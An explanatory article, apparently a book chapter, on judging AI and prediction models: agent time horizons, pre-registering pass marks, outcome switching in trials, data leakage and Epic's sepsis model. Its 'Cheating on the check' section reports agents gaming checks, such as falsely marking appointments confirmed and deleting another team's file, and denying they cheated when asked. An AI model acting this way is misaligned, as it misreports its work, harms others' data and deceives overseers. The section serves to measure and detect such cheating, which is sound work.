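The results probably understate how reliable models are on everyday easy questions, because the benchmark includes only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. They also don't show that people are more reliable than models. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested whether they could give 16 correct answers in a row.

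### How long a task an agent can complete

Most people needed about a minute for a question in Humanity's First Exam, but companies want agents to do work that takes hours or days. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures agents' ability to do longer tasks by their 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that the agent is predicted to complete half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, and when agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people do.

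METR pays skilled people to attempt software tasks and records how long the successful ones take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. One way to write such a curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

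*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025 and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

A company that gives a 27-hour task to an agent with a 27-hour horizon can expect it to fail about half the time. If b were 1, the same agent would have an 80% horizon of 6.75 hours and a 99% horizon of 16 minutes. The 50% horizon is most useful when failures are easy to notice and do little harm, such as when a programmer can throw away a bad attempt and start again.

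An agent with a 50% success rate may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR found that, of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company that knew which tasks the agent always completed could use it for those.

METR publishes 80% horizons but not 99% ones, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short. A few broken tasks could also distort the result, since even a perfect agent would seem unable to reach 99% if 2% of the tasks had faulty tests. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown in a similar way, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same.

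The clinic would learn more by testing the agent on calls like the ones the clinic receives. But to be 95% confident that the agent makes a mistake in fewer than 1 in 10,000 calls, the engineers would need to see it handle about 30,000 simulated calls without a mistake.

The human completion times used to calculate the horizons are also uncertain. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results under different assumptions about these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are hardly more difficult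 for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

These horizons also apply to tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes other tasks, from the November update, that require judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

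Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons are far shorter in real research than in estimates based on METR's data. At 80% success, he puts those estimates at 33 times the horizon for work inside OpenAI and 41 times the horizon for work inside Google. He extrapolated the METR figures from other capability scores, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but differences this large are a good reason for a company to measure success on its own work.

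### Cheating on the check

An agent can also pass a check without doing the work. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Suppose the clinic's engineers count a call as successful if the booking system lists the appointment as confirmed. The agent reaches 300 of 500 patients and confirms their appointments. If it also marks appointments as confirmed for 50 patients it never spoke to, its score rises from 60% to 70%, but attendance does not increase.

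In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates for other models, including 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

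Small differences between these rates may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also has a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The rates also don't show how much cheating has inflated a model's scores on other benchmarks, because those benchmarks offer different opportunities to cheat and Gray Swan doesn't only count attempts to fool a scorer. In one of its scenarios, for example, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

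Cheating can spread when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 pre-registered experiments with 20,111 agents. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

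Asking agents whether they cheated is not a reliable check. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

Language-model judges can miss cheating too. Yang (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, describes a test that asked models to find the exact commands an agent had used to cheat. The 169 records averaged 264 commands each, and typically only one was a cheat. The best model had an F1 score of about 65%. A team that only wants to discard suspicious runs may just need to know whether a run contains cheating, which should be easier to determine.

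METR checks for cheating before it publishes a time horizon. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the scores. In its 18-task study, METR found that some agents had copied the human solution from the project's public website, so it excluded those runs.

Efroni avoids relying on reviewers by planting loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The clinic could do the same by including simulated patients who never answer the phone, since any confirmed appointment for one of them would be false. This would catch invented confirmations, but not kinds of cheating the engineers hadn't thought of.

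## Setting pass marks and fixing them before results are seen

However the clinic scores its model, the managers need to decide what score is good enough before they see the test results. By the time the results arrive, the engineers will have spent months on the model and will want to use it, and almost any set of results contains an encouraging number. The managers need to settle six things beforehand: the metric to optimise, limits on the other metrics, a baseline, a pass mark, the amount of test data, and what to do about a borderline result.

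### The optimising metric and its constraints

An optimising metric is the single number a team uses to rank its models. A constraint metric only has to stay within a limit, and beating that limit does not raise a model's rank. Google calls these limits acceptability goals. Its examples are incorrect output below 0.1% and recall above 97% for the top five categories.

The clinic's optimising metric is precision among the 500 patients with the highest predicted risk each month. The managers add two constraints. Recall must be at least 20% among patients who need an interpreter, a small group that a model could easily miss. The list must also be ready by 8 a.m., when staff start phoning.

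The managers can test these limits on invented models before any real ones exist. Suppose model X has a precision of 53% and a recall of 21% among patients who need an interpreter, while model Y has 52% and 35%. Under the clinic's rule, the managers would choose X. If they find that unacceptable, their limit is too low, and they can raise it before anyone has a favourite model.

### Deriving the pass mark from the goal

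The clinic's pass mark of 50% precision comes from rearranging the earlier formula for misses prevented:

precision needed = misses to prevent / (calls × share of misses that a call prevents)

= 100 / (500 × 0.40) = 50%

The pass mark is only as reliable as the numbers used to set it, and the 40% is a guess. The table shows how much the pass mark depends on that guess.

| Share of misses that a call prevents | Precision needed |
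|---|---|
| 40% | 50% |
| 30% | 67% |
| 22%, as in the American primary care trial | 91% |
| 20% | 100% |

If calls prevent less than 20% of misses, no model can meet the goal with 500 calls. Testing the calls early may therefore be more useful than another month of work on the model. The clinic should also check that patients miss 1,000 appointments a month, because the number of misses to prevent depends on that figure. Google advises teams that don't yet track their business metric to start before setting a target for it.

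The model must also beat a baseline. Suppose phoning people who missed their previous appointment would give a precision of 30%, preventing 60 misses a month. A model with a precision of 45% would prevent 90. That would fall short of the goal but still be a clear improvement, so the plan should cover this case. The managers might decide to use such a model but not report the goal as met.

Engineers also need to tune the baseline as carefully as their own model. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) warn in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* that researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with, which makes the new method look better than it is.

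### Sample size and borderline results

Suppose the engineers test the model on one month of stored appointments, and 260 of the 500 flagged patients turn out to have missed theirs. The measured precision is 52%, which is above the pass mark. But a different month would have given a slightly different number, and the usual 95% interval for the true precision is

52% ± 1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 500)

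or about 48% to 56%. A model with a true precision of 48% would leave 904 misses a month, so the test does not establish that the model meets the mark. It doesn't show that the model falls short either. With 500 flags, the engineers would have to measure about 54.5% for the whole interval to lie above 50%.

They can work out beforehand how many flags they need. Let m be the pass mark and p the precision that they expect the model to have. To have an 80% chance of getting an interval entirely above m, they need about

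n = [(1.96 × √(m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − m)]²

flags, where 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

| True precision | Flags needed | Months of test data |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 10 |
| 55% | 780 | 2 |
| 60% | 190 | less than 1 |

A model that barely meets the pass mark thus needs far more test data than one that exceeds it by a wide margin. The engineers could aim for 55% and set aside two months. The interval accounts only for chance in which patients were in the test data, not for later changes in the patients, such as the one that helped to lower precision at the Zurich hospital.

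The clinic also needs a rule for intervals that include 50%. It could add two more months of data once, then go by the measured value. The rule has to limit the number of extensions, because if engineers keep adding data until the model passes, each addition is another chance for it to pass by luck.

The rule should be stricter when a mistake would do more harm. If the true precision is 48% instead of 50%, the clinic prevents four fewer misses a month. It could reasonably start phoning patients if the measured precision is 52% and the interval excludes a much worse value, such as 45%. A hospital choosing patients for surgery would have good reason to require the whole interval to lie above the pass mark.

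For experiments that compare pairs of separately trained networks, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) sets a tolerance in advance. The researchers calculate the proportion of pairs that differ by no more than the tolerance, and base their decision on a one-sided 95% confidence limit for that proportion. A one-sided limit suits a pass mark because only a shortfall matters.

A plan can also include a category for tests that turn out not to answer the question. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), which compares ways of prompting a language model, lists "premise not met" in advance as a possible result. The clinic could do the same, because its pass mark is based on 1,000 missed appointments a month. If patients missed only 850 a month during the test, the clinic would be meeting its goal without any calls. Precision would probably be lower too, since there would be fewer absentees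 to find, but it would make little sense to call the model a failure.

### Why late choices mislead

Suppose a new model is no better than the old one, and the engineers compare them on ten metrics. Each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a convincing improvement by luck. If the metrics are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If each of 20 independent metrics has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Metrics computed from the same predictions usually rise and fall together, so the real chance is lower, but it is still above 5%. Honest engineers can be misled if they look at the results and then conclude that the metric with the best score was the right one all along.

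Choosing one metric beforehand brings the chance of a false success back to 5%. A team that wants to keep all ten can require stronger evidence for each. If each metric has only a 0.5% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one among the ten stays just under 5%.

Another solution is to require the model to meet every criterion. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, registered four criteria for a language model and required it to meet all of them. This needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because a model that falls short on even one criterion has at most a 5% chance of passing that one by luck, and so at most a 5% chance of passing all four.

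However, requiring a model to pass every criterion makes it more likely that a good model will be rejected. If a good model has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent criteria, it has only a 41% chance of passing them all. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of how language models turn written theories into programs, requires 27 criteria to pass in each of two analyses. If those 27 criteria were independent and each had a 95% chance of passing, they would all pass only 25% of the time. The clinic avoids most of this problem by using one pass mark and two constraints.

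Late choices can also change a result even when chance plays no part. Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017), in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, used Twitter posts from February 2015 that linked to the 100 most popular websites. They predicted how far each post would spread from the past success of the person who posted it. They kept the data and the type of model the same and varied only the test design. For example, they could predict either the number of re-posts or whether a post would pass some threshold, leave out unpopular posts, and choose between several metrics.

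According to Hofman and colleagues, predicting whether a post will get at least ten re-posts gives an accuracy close to 100%. Predicting the number of re-posts for all posts gives an R² of about 35%, so the predictions explain about a third of the variation. The accuracy is high mainly because very few posts get that many re-posts. A researcher who tried both designs could publish the accuracy as a success and never mention the R².

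Hofman, Sharma and Watts stress that none of these designs is wrong in itself. However, some answer different questions. Researchers who watch a post spread for a while before predicting its final size get much better scores, but they are detecting success early instead of explaining it. Hofman and colleagues recommend reporting several metrics so that readers can see such differences. The clinic can do this and still have a single pass mark, by publishing ten metrics and judging the model by the one it chose beforehand.

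Re-using test data causes a similar problem. Suppose the engineers try 20 versions of the model on the same data, each with a true precision of 50% and each flagging 500 patients. If luck affected each version independently, the best one would score about 54% on average. On new data, it would score about 50%.

This does little harm on a validation set, as long as the test data stay untouched. But if the test score is disappointing and they adjust the model and test it again, they are using the test data as validation data and have nothing left for an unbiased check. Li's second evaluation is an example. The four criteria first applied to one model, and Li amended the registration to cover a second model before testing it. Both models used the same test data, and three design choices for the second model drew on the first model's test results. The amendment disclosed all three choices, so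 a reader can treat the second evaluation as weaker evidence than the first.

### A registration form in two phases

Pre-registration means making a dated record of the question, metrics and analysis before seeing results. It became widespread in psychology, medicine and economics in the decade before 2023. Hofman and colleagues adapted it to predictive models by dividing the form into two phases. Researchers complete phase A before training any model, and phase B after choosing a final model but before testing it.

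Before phase A, researchers may check the data for missing values and the range of each variable. They should not look at how the inputs relate to the outcome, because that would show them which version of the problem is easiest. The table shows the form with entries the clinic might make.

| Item | What the researcher records | The clinic's entry |
|---|---|---|
| A.1 Research question | The problem | Which patients will miss their appointments? |
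| A.2 Dependent variable | The outcome and how to measure it | Missed or attended, from booking records; arriving over 15 minutes late counts as a miss |
| A.3 Independent variables | The inputs to the model | Age, earlier absences, type of appointment |
| A.4 Training data | Where they come from | Twelve months of bookings, the last two for validation |
| A.5 Test data | Whether they are new or set aside | The next two months, in which staff made no calls |
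| A.6 Data transformations | Any filtering or changes | Leave out appointments that the clinic cancelled |
| A.7 Metrics | The measure of success, with any threshold | Precision among the 500 riskiest patients each month |
| A.8 Baselines | Methods for comparison | Phone patients who missed their previous appointment |
| A.9 Anything else | Other commitments | Pass mark of 50%, two constraints, rule for borderline results |
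| B.1 Prediction method | The type of model | Random forest |
| B.2 Model training | Settings, random seeds and computing budget | 500 trees, seed 7, one hour on one computer |
| B.3 Accessed test data | Any earlier use of the test data | None |
| B.4 Anything else | Secondary analyses | Precision by age group |
| B.5 Plan adjustments | Changes since phase A | Added the day of the week as an input |

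The form has no item for a pass mark, a sample size or a borderline rule, so the clinic enters its commitments under A.9. Without these commitments, the clinic would have fixed its metric but could still decide after the test that 47% was good enough. The type of model appears only in phase B because researchers can try as many models as they like during training without biasing the test score.

To see how people would use the form, Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students fill it in during 90-minute video sessions. The task was to predict depression in American teenagers using data from a 2016 survey. The students could choose from 12 outcome variables, such as agreement with "Life often seems meaningless", and 24 inputs. Before the sessions, they received training data with the outcomes shuffled, so they could get to know the variables without seeing which inputs predicted which outcomes.

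Many of the students found it hard to commit. One wanted to register both a classification and a regression, and several needed reminders to specify their variables or how they would fill in missing values. Hofman and colleagues think several would probably have tried both kinds of model otherwise and chosen between them based on the training results. Five of the six saw benefits in the form.

In the interviews afterwards, however, three of the six described re-using test data if the score was lower than they expected, even though they had just filled in a form meant to prevent this. One would try a smaller neural network, another would vary the settings and combinations of inputs, and the third would check the test accuracy to see whether changes had helped.

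Six students from one university are too small a sample to show how common the habit is, and they were only describing what they would do. The study had no comparison group working without the form, so it can't show how much pre-registration improves results, but it does suggest that a form is not enough by itself. The clinic could have someone outside the team keep the test data and run the final test once, as organisers of prediction competitions do when they keep the correct answers secret.

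### Registered plans in 2026

A language model complicates pre-registration because anyone can run it at any time. Suppose the clinic uses a language-model judge to score its phone agent's calls. The engineers could reword the judge's instructions until the agent passes, then register those instructions and run the test. Nobody could tell from the registration that they already knew the result.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to prevent p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Researchers settle their procedure using current models, register it with a list of eligible future models, and run it on the first of these to come out. They can't have tuned the procedure to that model because it didn't exist when they registered.

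The researchers tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models classified 100 peer reviews as written by people or by AI. The reviews were from 2020, before language models were widely available. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and should have picked the later day about half the time. The researchers counted a result as a hack if the models labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the later day at least 53% of the time.

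Across 20 models and 11 ways of prompting and running them, 17 of 23 hacks (73.9%) in the review task failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 (72.7%) in the diary task. The researchers also registered their own experiment in March 2026 and waited for the next eligible model, Grok 4.20. Six of seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on the new one. For someone registering on a random day in the period they studied, the median wait was 10.3 days.

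The diary result is less impressive than it looks, because a model that guessed at random on 100 diaries would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so about 69% of such hacks would disappear on the next model anyway. Pre-registration is partly meant to remove lucky results. But the figure is little evidence that the method also stops a prompt that systematically pushes models towards one answer, and more than a quarter of the hacks did carry over.

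Other researchers use software to make their plans hard to change unnoticed. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, put the predictions, prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts for each experiment in one file before producing any data. A program computed the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. Version control software, which records every change to a project's files, recalculated the hash at each update and rejected the update if the hash had changed. If a criterion turned out to have a real flaw, Zhang would publish a new version, flag the difference and leave the old file in place.

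A hash can show that a plan has not changed, but not when someone wrote it. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* acknowledges this limit. According to a private project archive, its plan was complete at 09:16 on 26 October 2026, but no outside body recorded the time. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), an experiment on networks of language models, also lacks an outside record, but it lists which three items the researchers fixed beforehand and which predictions they worked out later. The clinic could get an independent date for free by uploading its plan to a public registry such as the Open Science Framework, which lets researchers keep a plan private until they are ready to release it.

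A plan that names the metric may still leave open scoring choices that change how models rank. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) studied models that extract relationships between people, places and other things from documents, keeping the models' predictions fixed and changing one scoring choice at a time. In 57 comparisons between pairs of models, the order reversed 13 times. Ten reversals came from switching between a fixed threshold of 0.5 and a threshold suited to each model, and the other three came from using a corrected version of the answer key. The same models appear in several comparisons, so the 13 reversals are not 13 independent pieces of evidence.

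Lu and colleagues also show that two models cannot switch order if one's lead is larger than the combined change in their scores. Suppose counting late patients as misses changes any model's precision by at most 5 points. That could not reverse the order of models with 50% and 30% precision, but it could reverse the order of models with 52% and 48%. The clinic's plan therefore needs to define both precision and what counts as a miss.

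The audit shows that a study can be called "registered" even if its plan was fixed after some of the data existed and was also amended. Its researchers fixed the plan on 3 October 2026, and they describe this as locking the analysis, not the data. They recorded 147 amendments, each with a time, and reported the predictions that failed. This record is valuable because readers can trace what happened, but they have to check which results came from the original plan.

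### Outcome switching in clinical trials

Medicine has much more experience of whether researchers keep to registered plans. Many countries legally require researchers to register clinical trials and name the outcomes they will measure. Researchers judge the treatment mainly by the primary outcome, which plays the same role as the clinic's optimising metric. Outcome switching means reporting outcomes that differ from those in the plan.

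*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require authors to report every planned outcome and declare any changes. The researchers compared each of the 67 trial reports with the plan made before the trial began. If a report declared a change to an outcome, they counted that outcome as correctly reported.

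Even so, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had undeclared discrepancies. The reports presented 76% of the planned primary outcomes correctly and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial. The 87% includes trials with only minor discrepancies, so the 76% is a better guide to how often researchers kept their main commitment.

Goldacre and colleagues then wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every one they received. Some editors did not seem to understand that the guidelines allow changes as long as the authors declare them. The researchers followed this rule themselves when they added two outcomes to their own study and declared the change.

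Later, larger studies found the same problem. Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, examined trials that German university medical centres completed between 2009 and 2017. In a random sample of 292, 55% changed a primary outcome, and 23% made a major change, such as adding or dropping one. Researchers disclosed the change in the publication for only 2 of the 161 trials that had one. In 14% of the sample, researchers had edited the registry entry after the trial began, and a reader who compared the publication with only the latest version would have found no discrepancy.

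The rate of discrepancies between registered and published primary outcomes varies with the field and the definition of a discrepancy. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), which combines 89 earlier articles, estimates that 29% to 37% of studies have one. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) counted only major discrepancies and found them in 26.7% of 285 trials in gastroenterology and hepatology journals. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* cites a rate of 18% for cancer trials.

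Some of these changes have good reasons, but many make the results look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite a review in which eight studies examined how switching affected statistical significance. Switching favoured significant results in half of the trials where the researchers could tell.

A registered plan therefore lets other people detect a change, but only if someone compares the results with the original plan. It does not bind anyone by itself, and making it available may not be enough. The 2023 review mentions a trial in which sending information about registrations to journals' peer reviewers did not reduce discrepancies. Another study tested whether it was feasible to assign one reviewer to look for them.

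The clinic could copy that idea by asking someone outside the project to compare the final report with the first version of the plan, line by line. This check matters more inside an organisation than in medical trials, because outsiders will probably never see either document. It would also be quick, because the clinic has only one pass mark and two constraints. The trials that Goldacre and colleagues checked had an average of more than 13 planned outcomes each.

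### Objections to pre-registration

A plan need not stop engineers from improving the model, though some fear it will. One of the six students thought it would limit creativity, and another kept to a registered method of filling in missing values despite finding one that seemed better. But the form leaves the choice of model open, and the second student could have reported the new method under B.5. The plan is strict only after the test results are in, and even then researchers can depart from it if they say so and readers can judge the effect.

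The objection that a team can commit in advance to the wrong metric is harder to answer. Hofman and colleagues accept that a registered metric can be a poor proxy for success in real use. The care-management algorithm, for example, could have passed a registered test of how well it predicted costs and still overlooked sicker Black patients. The clinic could make a similar mistake by calling only people like patient A, which would meet the 50% mark but prevent just 25 misses.

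Pre-registration would not prevent either mistake, but it can make the cause easier to find if the plan includes the reasoning behind the pass mark. The clinic's plan includes its assumption that calls prevent 40% of misses. If precision is as expected but the calls prevent only 25 misses, the managers know that this assumption was wrong. If the plan had said only "precision of at least 50%", they would know that the model had passed but not why they had missed their goal.

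Pre-registration also suits exploratory work poorly. Engineers often don't know at the start which inputs matter or even which question they can answer with the data. One student worried that the form would have ruled out an earlier project that produced important insights into language models, then realised that the project was exploratory and didn't need registering. Hofman, Sharma and Watts consider exploration necessary and say researchers should be free to try different tasks, models and metrics while doing it. They ask only that researchers report the full sequence of choices and don't present the result as a confirmed hypothesis. Researchers can then register a plan to test the hypothesis on new data.

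The form also adds work, and it is more useful in some settings than in others. Hofman and colleagues expect it to help most when new data are hard to get, because researchers are then more likely to reuse the same test set. They expect less benefit when an organisation collects new data every day, since engineers will eventually notice that a model does worse than its test score. The clinic has 10,000 new appointments a month, so it would find out fairly soon, but only after staff had spent weeks phoning the wrong people. Writing a page of commitments before a final test takes little work and can prevent that. Engineers can skip the form for an early prototype, as long as nobody later presents the prototype's best score as a test result.

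## Why a good score can leave the outcome unchanged

Suppose the clinic's model passes its registered test with a precision of 50%, and staff start phoning the 500 patients it ranks as riskiest each month. The managers expect missed appointments to fall from 1,000 to 900, but after a few months the count settles at about 950. The problem could be at any step between the data and the outcome. Each possible cause shows up differently in the records, so the managers can check the steps in order.

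### Test data that differ from live use

A model can do well on stored records but badly in use if those records contain information that staff won't have when they need the prediction. Engineers call this data leakage. Suppose the booking software records the date of each patient's next appointment. Patients who miss an appointment usually rebook within days, so this date predicts absences very well in last year's records, but the field is still empty on the morning when staff call patients.

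Engineers can also cause leakage by mishandling the test data. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured the effects of five such mistakes by training models on the same data with and without each one. The table shows the average effect on AUC across eight datasets and three model types.

| Mistake | Change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Replacing a category with its average outcome, computed partly from test cases | +0.024 |
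| Choosing the model's inputs by looking at test outcomes | +0.019 |
| Copying a fifth of the test cases into the training data | +0.015 |
| Rescaling inputs using averages from all the data | 0.000 |
| Filling in missing values using medians from all the data | −0.001 |

The three mistakes that raised the score all let the model learn from the outcomes of test cases, and how much they raised it depended heavily on the data. Suppose the clinic's engineers replace each family doctor's name with the miss rate of that doctor's patients. If a doctor has only two patients in the records, each patient's own outcome makes up half of the rate. Sharma found that this mistake raised the AUC by 0.059 with about two records per category and by 0.006 with fifty. Sharma added artificial inputs to the datasets to isolate some of the effects, so the effect of leakage in real projects could be larger or smaller.

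Such errors are common in published research. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, found that they affected 329 papers across 17 fields. In a field they re-examined, every paper claiming that complex models beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, failed to reproduce because of leakage. By mid-2024, their running count had reached 648 papers in 30 fields.

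Live use can also differ from the test because conditions change, as when the mix of appointments shifted at the Zurich hospital. Engineers may miss this if they pick test records at random, because the training data then include records from the same weeks. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) found that random splits inflated the AUC by an average of 0.023 on datasets whose patterns changed over time. The clinic avoided this by testing on the two months after its training data.

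The clinic can check for either cause by running the model for a month without acting on its predictions, and saving each prediction on the day the model makes it. If precision is already far below the test result in the first week, leakage is a likely explanation, especially if the model relies mostly on one input. A slow decline in precision over several months suggests that the patients are changing.

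### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can kill within days, and early treatment improves a patient's chances. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the model across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

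The two results differ partly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that definition by detecting that a doctor has started to act. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's definition was not the one that matters to hospitals and patients, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

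### Predictions that tell staff what they already know

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined how much Epic's model depended on what doctors had already noticed. They evaluated the model on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, changing only which predictions they counted.

| Predictions counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| All predictions until the patient left hospital | 0.87 |
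| Those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Those made before doctors ordered any test or treatment that suggests sepsis | 0.47 |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than ranking patients at random. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, so many of the model's correct warnings probably came after someone had recognised the problem. Some of the drop may have other causes. The model has less data early in a stay. Doctors also order some of these tests without suspecting sepsis, so the strictest cut-off probably discards some useful predictions.

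In the 2021 study, only 183 of the 6,971 hospital stays with an alert involved a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would therefore have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

A model can also predict the right event too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they would have started 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, which many models learn to predict. A model that gave three hours' warning of Sepsis-3 would still alert these clinicians four hours after they would have started treatment, on average.

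Before showing staff the model's list, the clinic can check for this problem by asking them whom they would phone. Suppose they would phone people who missed their previous appointment, and this rule would find 150 absentees. If all 150 are also among the 250 absentees on the model's list, the model adds only 100. If 40% of calls succeed, the model's list prevents 100 misses, but the staff's rule would have prevented 60 of those anyway, so the model prevents 40 more.

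Epic disputed the claim that its model had no benefit. A spokesperson told Becker's, a hospital trade publication, that several organisations had reported better patient outcomes after using the model with different workflows. Epic had released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems.

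The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its AUC was still at least 0.80 counting only predictions made before doctors' first relevant orders, so it depends much less on doctors' suspicions. False alarms remain a problem. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. To find one case that would develop within 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts.

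More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, while 95 used the second. The 2026 study did not measure whether either version saved lives.

### Losses between the list and the patient

Even when a prediction is new and correct, someone has to act on it. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring separately whether predictions change decisions and whether those decisions change outcomes.

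The clinic's original plan assumed that staff would make all 500 calls and that the calls would prevent 40% of misses among the patients called. Suppose the clinic finds from its call log that staff run out of time after phoning 80% of the list, and that 60% of the patients they phone answer. Suppose also that the 40% effect applies only to patients who answer.

| Step | Share who reach it | Likely absentees left |
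|---|---|---|
| On the model's list | | 250 |
| Staff phone them | 80% | 200 |
| They answer | 60% | 120 |
| They attend because of the call | 40% | 48 |

The calls therefore prevent 48 misses instead of 100:

250 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 48

This leaves 952 missed appointments, which is what the managers observed, even though the model performs as well as it did in testing. A better model alone would not be enough. Even if all 500 patients on the list were going to miss their appointments, the same losses would leave only 96 prevented misses, just short of the clinic's goal. With the existing model, the clinic could raise the number of prevented misses from 48 to 80 by making every call and trying again until 80% of patients answered.

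The shares in the table apply to likely absentees, not to everyone on the list. People who miss appointments may be harder to reach by phone, so an answer rate computed from all calls could be too high for them.

Hospitals have had mixed results with alerts for similar reasons. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML-Enabled Interventions*, a review of studies in nursing, describes a trial that switched on a septic-shock alert at different sites in random order. About 39% of patients received early treatment whether or not staff could see the alert. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial of 598 emergency patients in which a sepsis warning that also notified a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. The trials used different models and patients, so the pharmacist may not explain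 the whole difference. But a message to someone who can prepare the drug prompts action more clearly than a warning on a screen, particularly when most warnings are false.

### Wisconsin's dropout warning system

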